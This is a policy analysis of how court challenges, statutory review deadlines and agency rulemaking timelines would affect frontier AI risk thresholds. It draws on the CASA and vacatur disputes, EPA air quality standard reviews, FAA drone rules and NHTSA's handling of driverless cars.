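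Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has made the CASA decision sound much broader than it is. Challengers can still seek class actions, complete-relief injunctions and universal remedies under the APA, and associations and states can still sue. The APA remedies matter most for agency rules. They may also reach presidential orders. Agencies usually have to carry out those orders, and Just Security pointed out soon after the decision that plaintiffs can then ask a court to set aside what the agencies did.

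The government disputes that vacatur is legal. Section 706 requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the Justice Department has argued since 2018 that this means only disregarding a rule in the case at hand. When the government's lawyer made this argument to the Supreme Court in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical" and joked that judges on his old court vacate regulations "five times before breakfast." The Court expressly left the question open in *CASA*. *APA Vacatur and the Complete-Relief Principle*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, argues that the decision's logic nevertheless allows a court to vacate a rule only when the plaintiff can't otherwise get complete relief.

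Lower courts have mostly disagreed. *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*, from Crowell & Moring, describes one decision that followed the APA's text and an earlier appeals court ruling that reached the same conclusion. The law on stays is less settled, because at least one decision in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treated *CASA* as "useful guidance" on how far a stay should reach. In March 2026 a judge in Washington canceled the government's moves to shrink the agency that runs Voice of America, without needing an injunction. Judge Moss canceled parts of the immigration appeals rule the same month.

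Courts have continued to issue universal injunctions since *Trump v. CASA*. Of the 34 issued in the second Trump administration before that ruling, 14 were still in effect a year after it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). Courts had overturned five, but only one of those decisions relied even partly on *CASA*. Judges issued another 16 in the year after the ruling, including one in October 2025 that blocked a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on personal financial data and one in June 2026 that permanently blocked parts of an executive order on elections. Judges issued universal injunctions less often than before *CASA*, but President Trump also signed fewer executive orders that could be challenged.

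*CASA* would probably make little difference to a frontier AI rule, even if the Supreme Court later abolished vacatur. Unlike millions of people, eight developers can all join one lawsuit, or their trade association can sue for them. If one developer won an exemption, its competitors would also have a strong reason to ask for the same one.

The dispute over vacatur matters more to the people a rule is meant to protect. If a safety group sues because a threshold is too lax, an order limited to the group would be useless, because the agency doesn't regulate the group. In a 2024 opinion, Justice Kavanaugh made this argument for keeping vacatur. But vacatur might not help the group either, since canceling a weak threshold could leave no threshold at all. The group would do better to ask the court to return the rule to the agency without vacating it and set a deadline for a stricter one.

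### How often rules are challenged and how often they survive

Johnson's *Ossification's demise?*, a study of EPA rules from 2001 to 2005, found that close to 80% of the most expensive ones were challenged in court. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, found almost the same rate over a longer period. Officials and scholars repeated for decades that 80% of EPA's rules are challenged, but *Litigating EPA Rules* (Coglianese and Walters, 2020) traces that figure to a rough guess by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency. An earlier count by Coglianese found much lower rates, according to Johnson.

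| Rules | Share challenged | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| All EPA rules | 26% | Coglianese |
| EPA's significant rules | 35% | Coglianese |
| EPA's economically significant rules, 2001–2005 | 75% | Johnson |
| EPA's major rules, 1996 to January 2021 | 76% | Dimenstein and colleagues |
| Health and Human Services' major rules, same period | 18% | Dimenstein and colleagues |
| All agencies' major rules, same period | 21% | Dimenstein and colleagues |

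The 80% figure is therefore badly wrong for EPA's rules overall but about right for the ones that cost industry the most. The rate for all agencies has grown, from just under 17% of the Clinton administration's major rules to just over 28% of the first Trump administration's.

Agencies often lose when a case reaches a decision. Of the 320 major rules that courts ruled on, 49% survived completely. The share was 63% for the Clinton administration and 31% for the first Trump administration, and early figures for the Biden administration fell in between. But the rules that lost at least partly in court, about 163, were only about 9% of the 1,870 major rules that agencies issued, because most rules are never challenged in court.

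EPA is the better comparison for a first AI risk threshold, which well-funded companies would probably oppose. Its major rules survived completely in only 36% of decided cases, but Dimenstein and colleagues put its success rate at about 62% by also counting as wins the mixed results in which the court left the rule in force. If an AI agency had the same success rate, and opponents challenged 76% of its major rules in court, up to 29% of all its major rules would suffer a defeat more serious than those mixed results. The true figure would be lower because some lawsuits end without a decision.

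Challengers can look for sympathetic judges unless the statute names a court, and this adds uncertainty. They filed over half of the lawsuits against the Clinton administration's major rules in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that specializes in such cases, compared with 12% for the first Trump administration. Almost 40% of challenges to the Biden administration's major rules began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or in one of its trial courts. Congress could prevent challengers from choosing the court by sending every challenge to an AI threshold to the D.C. Circuit.

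However, that court is slow. In the year to September 2025, its agency cases took a median of 17.1 months from filing to final decision, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025). Written arguments took about seven months, the wait for a hearing about four, and the decision nearly six. The Fifth Circuit's median was 8.5 months, though the comparison is rough because these figures cover all agency cases, including individual immigration appeals. At METR's recent doubling time, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about 16-fold in 17.1 months.

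A rule normally remains in force during a court challenge, so a slow case does little harm unless the court suspends the rule. Rules that loosen requirements also remain in force, and Hart-Curran and Kranz warn that a later defeat in court may not undo their consequences. If an agency unlawfully raised an AI risk threshold, a developer could publish a model's weights long before a judge restored the old threshold.

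### The Clean Power Plan and the non-compete rule

Lawsuits against two expensive and controversial rules proceeded differently. The Clean Power Plan was EPA's attempt to cut carbon dioxide emissions from existing power plants. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) non-compete rule would have banned most contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. The FTC estimated that such contracts cover about 30 million Americans.

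| | Clean Power Plan | Non-compete rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | June 18, 2014 | January 19, 2023 |
| Final rule | October 23, 2015 | April 23, 2024 |
| First suspension | February 9, 2016, for everyone | July 3, 2024, for the challengers |
| Decisive ruling | June 30, 2022 | August 20, 2024 |
| Final rule to first suspension | 109 days | 71 days |
| Final rule to decisive ruling | 6 years 8 months | 119 days |

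The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before any court had decided whether it was lawful, and no power plant had to comply with it. The appeals court heard arguments that September but never ruled on the plan, because the new Trump administration asked it to wait. EPA repealed the plan in 2019, and in January 2021 the appeals court threw out the repeal. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that EPA had lacked the authority to require a shift from coal to cleaner sources of power.

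By then, as Justice Kagan noted in her dissent, the power industry had already met the plan's national target for 2030, mainly because gas and renewable energy had become cheaper. The target was out of date before the litigation ended, and numbers in AI policy are likely to become outdated faster.

The non-compete case moved quickly because a Texas trial judge went straight from an early suspension of the rule to a final ruling. Ryan, a tax services firm, sued on the day the FTC adopted the rule, and several business groups joined. In July the judge suspended the rule for these challengers only. In August, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas set the rule aside for everyone, 15 days before it was to take effect. The judge rejected the FTC's request to limit the ruling to the challengers because the APA "does not contemplate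 party-specific relief."

The court gave two reasons. First, the FTC had relied on a general phrase in its 1914 statute about making "rules and regulations," which the judge read as covering only internal housekeeping. The agency had issued no binding rule under that phrase since 1978. Second, the judge found the rule arbitrary and capricious, the APA's term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably explained. In the judge's view, studies of state laws could not support a national ban because no state had banned non-competes so broadly, and the FTC had not properly considered narrower alternatives.

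An AI agency could run into both problems. If Congress had not clearly given it power to set a compute threshold, careful evidence would not make the rule lawful. Even with that power, it would have to explain why it chose one threshold for all models instead of, say, a separate test for models trained on biological data.

The FTC appealed, but after a change of administration it announced that it had voted 3–1 to drop the case. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) dates the withdrawal to September 5, 2025. The agency did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations until February 2026 (FTC, *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule*, 2026).

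The other two rules in that notice failed because the FTC had skipped required steps. According to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026), one appeals court canceled changes to the FTC's rule on subscriptions because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of their effects. Another ruled against a regulation on car dealers because the FTC had not issued an advance notice, which its own procedures required. Each step would probably have added some months to the rulemaking.

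### Loper Bright, major questions and Corner Post

Three recent lines of Supreme Court decisions affect how likely an AI threshold is to survive a court challenge. *Loper Bright* ended the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) quotes scholars who fear that agencies will now struggle to regulate at all.

A statute might cover models whose "training" uses more than 10^26 operations, and the agency might decide that training includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial data. Under *Chevron*, a court would have asked whether this reading was reasonable. Now the judge decides what "training" means and may disagree with the agency. If Congress had expressly told the agency to define the term, the court would mainly check that the agency stayed within that authority and explained its definition.

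*Loper Bright* may have less practical effect than the reaction to it suggests. In *Deference Realities*, a historical study of agencies' results in court, Stiglitz (2026) warns that the link between deference doctrines and those results is unclear, and that the doctrines may not affect outcomes at all. Agencies also lose for reasons unrelated to *Chevron*. Revesz cites two decisions about EPA as further obstacles. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the agency for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one important objection.

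The major questions doctrine is the bigger threat to an agency that relies on an old statute. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, having already used it to end OSHA's vaccine-or-test standard. A court could easily conclude that controlling the release of frontier models is a major question and that a general consumer protection or national defense law doesn't clearly authorize it. A new statute that ordered the agency to set a compute threshold would largely remove this risk for the threshold itself, but not for a later switch to another measure.

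The general time limit for suing the federal government is six years. Most courts had counted from when an agency published its rule, but in *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the count starts when the rule first injures the person suing. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 regulation on debit card fees. New AI companies appear all the time, so an AI threshold might never be completely safe from challenge.

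This problem should be manageable. Congress often sets a much shorter deadline for challenges in a particular statute, such as 60 days in the Clean Air Act, and could do the same for AI. If the agency updated its threshold every year or two, few people would bother to challenge an old number. The method for counting training compute would last longer, so it would be more exposed to challenges.

### How the prospect of a lawsuit slows an agency

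A court reviewing a rule generally considers only the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave when it made the decision. The agency can't repair a weak explanation after someone sues. It also has to disclose its main studies in time for the public to comment on them, so it must do much of the research and analysis before it publishes a proposal.

The FTC began studying non-compete contracts in 2018, five years before it proposed the rule, and took only 15 months from proposal to final rule. The judge still found the evidence inadequate. That decision gives officials good reason to commission another study before proposing a rule.

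Nobody has measured how much time this caution adds. Johnson found that EPA usually finished rules within a year and a half to two years of proposing them, but did not study the work before the proposal or the rules the agency decided not to write. Johnson thinks a 75% chance of a lawsuit gives an agency that dislikes litigation an obvious reason to avoid rulemaking. Officials might leave an outdated AI risk threshold in place because changing it would invite a new lawsuit.

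### The case for judicial review

In the early 1970s, Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit predicted that the prospect of judicial review would push agencies to improve their own decisions, so that courts would eventually have less to correct. Coglianese and Walters find some support for this at EPA. The agency learned early to manage legal risk through professional analysis and internal checks, and for most of its 50 years the courts overturned relatively few of its rules. It has also issued tens of thousands of rules, which makes it hard to argue that lawsuits brought rulemaking to a halt.

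Judicial review would be useful for an AI threshold. An agency that expects a judge to ask why it chose 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 is more likely to have an answer. Review also limits favoritism, which would be a danger when a rule covers so few companies and one of them may have allies in the White House.

Judges mostly examine an agency's authority, procedure and reasoning, and they can't test whether a threshold identifies the dangerous models. Whether they uphold or cancel a threshold may therefore depend more on how thoroughly the agency explained it than on how well it works.

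### Statutes go to court too

A threshold that a legislature writes into law can also be challenged in court. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, and a federal judge suspended most of it 15 days later on free-speech grounds. Developers could argue that a law requiring them to publish safety reports compels speech, or that a state law interferes with interstate commerce.

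A federal statute is still harder to stop than a rule. Challengers generally have to show that it violates the Constitution. They can't win by showing that Congress ignored comments, skipped an analysis or explained itself badly, which are common reasons agencies lose. Courts can't vacate a statute under the APA, so after *CASA* a trial judge who found a federal AI law unconstitutional could usually protect only the companies that had sued. If an agency lowered a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, a developer could challenge the evidence, the reasoning and every step of the procedure, but it would have few arguments against the same change made by Congress.

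## Deadlines for updating air quality standards

An agency that worries about lawsuits may leave an outdated limit alone unless Congress has ordered it to revisit the limit by a certain date. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has set deadlines for EPA to revisit the national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS), which limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. This is probably the longest test of a legal duty to keep risk limits current.

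### What section 109(d) requires

EPA must make each health standard strict enough to protect the public with some margin of safety, and it may not consider cost. Section 109(d) of the Clean Air Act told EPA to complete a "thorough review" of every standard and the science behind it by the end of 1980, and again every five years. EPA must then make any appropriate revisions, and it may act "earlier or more frequently." An appeals court quotes this section in *Commonwealth of Kentucky, et al., Petitioners v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw).

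EPA's *Process of Reviewing the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* describes the usual steps:

1. **Plan.** EPA asks the public for new evidence and publishes a schedule and a list of the main scientific questions.
2. **Science assessment.** Staff evaluate the research on the pollutant's effects.
3. **Risk assessment, if warranted.** Staff estimate how much harm would remain if the air just met the current standard, or a different one.
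4. **Policy assessment.** Staff set out the options for keeping or changing the standard.
5. **Proposal.** EPA publishes its proposed decision, takes comments and usually holds hearings.
6. **Final decision.** EPA keeps or changes the standard.

An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews drafts of the assessments, and the public can comment on them. EPA may depart from the panel's advice but must explain why.

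### The record since 1971

The table uses EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and the matching timelines for ozone, lead, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. It covers only the health standards, not the separate ones that protect things like crops. The dates in the last column are five years after the latest full review.

| Pollutant | Standard set or changed | Reviewed and kept | Years between decisions | Next review due (overdue by, in April 2026) |
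|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 1971, 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013, 2024 | 2020 | 16, 10, 9, 6, 8, 3 | December 2025 (4 months) |
| Ozone | 1971, 1979, 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 | 8, 14, 4, 11, 8, 5 | December 2025 (4 months) |
| Lead | 1978, 2008 | 2016 | 30, 8 | October 2021 (4.5 years) |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 14, 9, 17 | August 2016 (9.7 years) |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1971, 2010 | 1985, 1996, 2018 | 14, 11, 13, 8 | April 2023 (3 years) |
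| Sulfur dioxide | 1971, 2010 | 1996, 2019 | 25, 14, 9 | March 2024 (2 years) |

EPA has completed 22 reviews since the first deadline in 1980, not counting the 2024 particle standard, which was a voluntary early revision. Only the 1997 ozone review came within five years of the previous decision, though the 2020 ozone review missed the deadline by about two months. The median gap was about ten years, twice the statutory limit, although some of the longest gaps began before the five-year requirement existed. EPA has become faster. The seven reviews it completed from 2013 to 2020 each came five to nine years after the previous decision.

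The lead standard is the worst case. EPA reviewed it in 2008, after 30 years, and cut the limit by 90%. That is a tenfold reduction, the same ratio as between 10^26 and 10^25 training operations.

Twelve of the 22 reviews left the health standard unchanged, which can be the right result if the limit is still sound. Reviews have also let EPA change what it measures. The 1971 particle standard counted all suspended particles, the 1987 standard counted only those up to 10 micrometers across, and the 1997 standard added a separate limit for those up to 2.5 micrometers. A duty to review only the numerical limit would not have covered these changes. AI thresholds based on training compute may also need a different measure if compute stops tracking risk.

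EPA is late on much more than these standards. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, William Yeatman examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines for factories, power plants and other fixed sources of pollution. EPA missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. For rules covering whole industries, the average delay was 7.8 years. Yeatman blames the agency's priorities, noting that EPA never asked Congress for more time and preferred programs it chose itself. The institute is an advocacy group critical of EPA, and in October 2026 it joined a legal brief against the 2024 particle standard, according to *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (Watts Up With That?, 2026). Yeatman's explanation for the delays is therefore open to doubt, but EPA's own timelines support the finding that it is normally late.

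The standards may still have done a lot of good, because a limit that is overdue for review stays in force and can keep reducing pollution. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program cites an EPA estimate that emissions of the six pollutants fell by 71% between 1980 and 2021, while the economy grew by 182%. Other rules contributed to the fall in emissions.

### How a lawsuit sets the schedule

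The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue EPA for failing to perform a duty that the statute makes mandatory. Without a deadline, a challenger has to persuade a judge that the agency's delay is unreasonable, but when the statute sets one, the challenger only has to show that EPA missed it. The parties then usually argue about how much more time EPA needs, until a court order or settlement sets dates for the decision. The judge can't tell EPA what the new standard should be.

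Lawsuits like this produced many of the decisions in the table. The American Lung Association sued over ozone in 1991, and EPA completed that review in 1993 (EPA, *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards*). EPA reviewed lead under a court order (Congressional Research Service, *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*, 2010) and made its 2011 carbon monoxide decision on a court's schedule (EPA, *Review of National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Carbon Monoxide*, 2011). After EPA missed a 2015 deadline for nitrogen dioxide, a lawsuit led to an order to decide within a year (Lion Technology, *EPA Proposes Keeping Current NAAQS for Nitrogen Dioxide*).

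Delay can cause deaths even when a lawsuit eventually succeeds. Legal Planet's *the long slow path to improved air quality standards* (2013) used EPA's estimates of health benefits to calculate that delaying the fine-particle standard from August 2011 to December 2012 caused 600 to 1,300 deaths.

Yeatman objects that missed deadlines let activists set EPA's agenda through "sue-and-settle" lawsuits. Lawsuits do influence which standard EPA works on first, but they affect the result much less, since EPA kept the existing carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide standards after courts made it decide.

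This lack of control explains why the suits had stopped by spring 2026. According to *NAAQS*, an April 2026 review by the law firm Jenner & Block, five of the six standards were overdue for the review that the statute still required, but nobody had sued to force EPA to act. Environmental groups, which usually enforced the deadlines, expected the Trump administration to reach decisions they would dislike, and they preferred no review to a bad one.

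### The fine-particle case

In December 2020, under President Trump, EPA kept the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Its advisory panel had split over whether to lower the limit. After President Biden took office, EPA decided that newer studies might justify a stricter limit. It wrote a supplement to its 2019 science assessment, covering selected new studies, rather than begin another full review.

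The panel now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and a majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10. EPA chose 9.0. Most of the panel's members were new, so the new evidence may not fully explain the new advice. But one of the two members who served both times had supported 12 in the earlier review and changed position.

EPA announced this reconsideration on June 10, 2021, and published the new standard 1,000 days later, on March 6, 2024. This was a shorter process than a full review. At its recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index would rise by about 38 points in 1,000 days.

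Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. The D.C. Circuit heard arguments in December 2024, and the new Trump administration then asked it to wait. EPA first said it would write a rule to replace the standard. On November 24, 2025, it instead asked the court to cancel the standard, arguing that EPA had acted unlawfully by skipping the thorough review and ignoring costs. Cancellation would have restored the limit of 12 without a proposed rule or public comments. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules it no longer wants to defend.

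On June 26, 2026, the court unanimously refused. It held that EPA must do the thorough review every five years but not for an update in between. The word "thorough" does not appear in the sentence that allows early action, and EPA already had power to revise standards before Congress added the five-year duty. The court added that making EPA study research unlikely to affect the standard "could delay but not improve the result." An early update still needs a reasoned explanation and doesn't excuse EPA from the next full review. The court rejected the argument about cost because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards.

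Business groups asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to take the case, and so did 25 states led by Kentucky and West Virginia, according to Law360's *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that the permission to act early changes only the timing, so an early revision needs the same thorough review as any other. EPA had never before revised a standard without one. The petition also points out that the sentence leaves out other requirements that still apply, such as the health test, so the missing word may mean little. That point about the text is fair, but the court's reading makes more sense of the permission, which would save little time if every revision needed a thorough review.

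The Chamber also worries that the standard will soon be hard to undo. If EPA loosens a standard after certain steps, areas that had violated the old one must keep equally strict controls. EPA missed a February 2026 deadline to identify which areas violate the standard, which is one of the first steps in carrying it out. Health and environmental groups did sue over this deadline, because meeting it would put a stricter standard into practice. They sued within about two months, and about three months later, on July 17, a judge ordered EPA to finish by February 2027, a year late.

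On January 21, 2026, a House committee approved bills that would extend the time between reviews from five years to ten and let EPA give some weight to whether areas could meet a new standard. The law firm Baker Botts, in *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* (2026), expects longer cycles to give companies more certainty but notes that narrow margins in Congress make passage difficult. Ten years is close to EPA's median gap since 1980, so the bills would make its past pace legal. They would also remove much of the pressure to keep reviews as fast as they have been recently, and EPA might miss a ten-year deadline too.

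### A review duty for AI thresholds

The best argument for a review duty is the record of OSHA, which had none and left most of its early industry standards unchanged for about four decades. EPA has reviewed all six air standards at least twice since 1980 and changed five of them. The comparison favors EPA because it has far fewer standards to maintain, but a deadline and the threat of a lawsuit probably explain part of the difference.

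The history of air quality standards also gives some support to the agility claim's second premise, that agencies can change limits faster than legislatures. EPA has changed its health standards ten times since 1990, when Congress last made major amendments to the Act. But Congress had left the standards to EPA and had little reason to change them itself, so the comparison is not a real test of which is faster.

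AI thresholds need review much more often than air standards. A given dose of lead harms a child as much today as it did in 1978, so an air standard becomes outdated mainly because scientists learn more. An AI threshold can become outdated because the technology changes. At the recent growth rate, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter would grow about 100-fold in five years.

An agency that had to follow all of EPA's steps would miss a one-year deadline every time, since even EPA's shortcut took 1,000 days. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the Clean Air Act suggests a better arrangement. Congress could require a narrow check of the threshold's value every year, limited to the relevant evidence, and a full review of what the threshold measures every three or four years. It should state explicitly that the annual update does not need the full review. The D.C. Circuit did not settle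 that question for EPA's shortcut until more than two years after EPA published the standard, and by then EPA had stopped defending it.

Congress would also have to decide who can enforce the schedule. If it let citizens sue, AI safety groups would face the same choice that environmental groups faced in 2026. Under an administration that wanted looser rules, they might prefer an outdated threshold to a new one. Developers could sue instead, hoping for a higher threshold, and the review they forced might leave the public worse off.

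## Rules for drones and automated vehicles

The pollutants that EPA limits stay the same from one review to the next, but two Transportation Department agencies have had to write rules for technologies that kept changing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls who may fly, so companies needed its permission to use drones commercially. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicle equipment but doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale, so a company could put driverless cars on the road before any federal rule dealt with them.

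### Small drones and remote identification

In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to integrate drones safely into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. The agency has proceeded in phases and is still working toward full integration, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

| Rule | Proposal | Final rule published | Takes effect in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
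| Small drones (Part 107) | February 23, 2015 | June 28, 2016 | August 29, 2016 |
| Remote identification | December 31, 2019 | January 15, 2021 | March 16, 2024 |
| Flight beyond the operator's sight (Part 108) | August 7, 2025 | Under White House review on December 3, 2026 | Not yet |

Part 107 took a fairly ordinary 16 months from proposal to publication. But it came more than four years after the statute and nine months after the deadline, and it covered only the simplest flights. It let people fly drones under 55 pounds for business, in daylight, below 400 feet and within sight of the operator.

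Companies that wanted to fly before then needed individual exemptions. The FAA granted the first ones to film companies in September 2014 and had granted more than 5,000 by the time Part 107 took effect. Exemption holders generally needed someone with an aircraft pilot's license to fly the drone, while Part 107 required only a written test. Commercial flying therefore continued during the wait, but the wait made it expensive for small businesses.

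The FAA moved much faster on registration. In October 2015 the Transportation Department announced that drone owners would have to register, and the FAA published an interim final rule 58 days later. In May 2017 an appeals court struck down the rule for hobbyists because the 2012 statute barred the FAA from writing new rules for model aircraft, a problem that taking comments first would not have fixed. Congress restored registration that December.

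Remote identification works like a license plate that a drone broadcasts by radio. The FAA took only a year to turn its proposal into a final rule, despite receiving about 53,000 comments. In the final rule, it dropped a plan to make drones also report over the internet. It began enforcing the rule 38 months later. Pilots originally had until September 2023 to comply, but the FAA gave them six more months because the broadcasting equipment was scarce. An AI reporting rule would need no new hardware, so it should not need such a long transition.

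### Flight beyond the operator's sight

A drone that has to stay within sight is of little use for deliveries or long inspection routes. The FAA set up a committee on longer flights in June 2021. The committee reported in March 2022, and the agency published its proposed rule more than three years later.

| Deadline | Source of the deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by September 16, 2024 | 2024 statute | FAA published it almost 11 months late |
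| Final rule by February 1, 2026 | President Trump's order of June 2025 | FAA missed it |
| Final rule by December 7, 2026 | 2024 statute, 16 months after the proposal | Still under White House review on December 3 |

The 2024 statute sets the deadline for the final rule by counting from the day the FAA published its proposal (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). If the agency had published on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. Because it published late, the deadline is almost 11 months later. A statute that sets deadlines for an AI threshold should use fixed calendar dates to avoid this.

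The main dispute is about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, with exceptions near airports and in some other airspace. According to the drone software company AirData, more than half of the nearly 3,100 comments addressed right-of-way. The FAA reopened comments on the subject for two weeks in January and February 2026. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, blames this dispute, not "bureaucratic drift," for the missed February deadline. That is plausible for 2026, but a dispute over the proposal's text can't explain why the proposal itself was late.

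The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). By December 3 it had been there for 146 days, well beyond the 90-day limit, even though the President had personally ordered a faster schedule. His support therefore doesn't guarantee a quick review.

Some companies have flown drones beyond the operator's sight throughout this period, but only with individual permission. The FAA exempted several delivery and inspection companies in 2023 and grants waivers from Part 107. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with the kind of certificate that charter airlines hold, and more than 2,000 agricultural operators. The agency now uses AI to help process waivers. Part 108 would let qualified operators fly routinely without case-specific waivers, according to *Beyond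 Line of Sight*, a policy analysis from the think tank CSIS. The technology is available, and companies mainly lack permission to use it on a large scale.

### Driverless cars without driving standards

NHTSA began with guidance that asked developers in September 2016 to submit voluntary safety assessments on 15 topics. A year later it replaced the guidance with a shorter version. It then looked for existing standards that assumed a human driver. It asked for public comments in January 2018 and issued an advance notice in May 2019 about how to test the brakes and other systems of cars without manual controls.

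The first binding result was a rule on protecting passengers in a crash. NHTSA proposed it on March 30, 2020, and published the final version exactly two years later. Among other things, the rule settled how the standards apply to a front left seat that has no steering wheel. It set no requirements for how well the car drives.

| Date | Federal action | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NHTSA proposes the occupant protection rule | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
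| March 2022 | NHTSA publishes the final rule | |
| May 2024 | | Waymo gives more than 50,000 paid rides a week |
| January 2025 | NHTSA proposes AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program | |
| February 2025 | | Waymo gives more than 200,000 paid rides a week |
| November 2025 | | Waymo offers freeway rides in three metropolitan areas |
| June 2026 | NHTSA withdraws AV STEP | |
| July 2026 | NHTSA announces a three-year project toward driving standards | |
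| November 2026 | No federal driving standards | Waymo gives more than 500,000 rides a week |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, grew about tenfold in the 30 months to November 2026, when Fortune reported the last figure in the table. A typical first AI rule could easily take that long. Waymo didn't need to wait for a new rule because it put its driving system into ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels and pedals. Those cars already met federal equipment standards, and manufacturers certify this themselves.

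The standards did hold back vehicles without such controls. A company can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of its regulations, but the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The delivery company Nuro got one in February 2020 for a small vehicle that carries no people. General Motors asked for one in February 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi without manual controls. NHTSA had not decided when General Motors ended work on the vehicle in 2024. Regulatory uncertainty was part of the reason for stopping, according to Transport Topics, but the company had other reasons, including an accident at its robotaxi business, Cruise.

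Zoox received the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls on July 30, 2026, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox already had 105 vehicles that it could demonstrate but not use for paid rides. The exemption lets it deploy up to 5,000 over two years if it keeps reporting data.

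NHTSA's decision also shows how little of the risk its standards cover. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver. NHTSA added that it had no authority to demand better driving as part of an exemption decision. Officials could compare the vehicle's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but they could not require the software to recognize a construction zone.

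### AV STEP and the 2025 framework

The Biden administration proposed AV STEP to fill this gap. Companies that joined would have reported data and had an independent assessor examine their safety work, in exchange for possible exemptions. NHTSA published the proposal on January 15, 2025, and withdrew it 527 days later.

The agency's main reason was that few companies would join. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), carmakers had commented that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory, because it didn't think unproven technology should operate on public roads. Both comments point to the same weakness, which is that a company that could already put its cars on the road had little reason to volunteer for more oversight. The voluntary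 AI framework of August 2026 could have this problem too, although developers also want the government's goodwill.

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced its own framework, which aims to make driverless cars safe and remove obstacles to selling them. So far NHTSA has made more progress on removing obstacles. In the first half of 2026 it proposed changes to standards on gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, tire labels and brakes. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes further proposals on lighting and equipment in October.

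The brake proposal of June 26 is an example of an easy update. The existing standard requires a foot pedal. NHTSA would drop that requirement for cars that no human can drive and measure their stopping distance from the moment the computer sends the braking command. The required distance would stay the same. Even so, NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days after a law firm asked for more time. The agency expects companies to need fewer exemptions once it finishes these changes.

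Standards for how automated vehicles drive are much further off. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a $5 million partnership with technical experts to gather data for those standards over three years, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. That work would end in 2029, 13 years after the first guidance, and NHTSA would still have to turn the results into a rule.

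### Crash reports by order

NHTSA acted much faster when it only wanted information. On June 29, 2021, it issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. NHTSA didn't publish a proposal first, because its statute lets it demand information from companies when it looks for safety defects.

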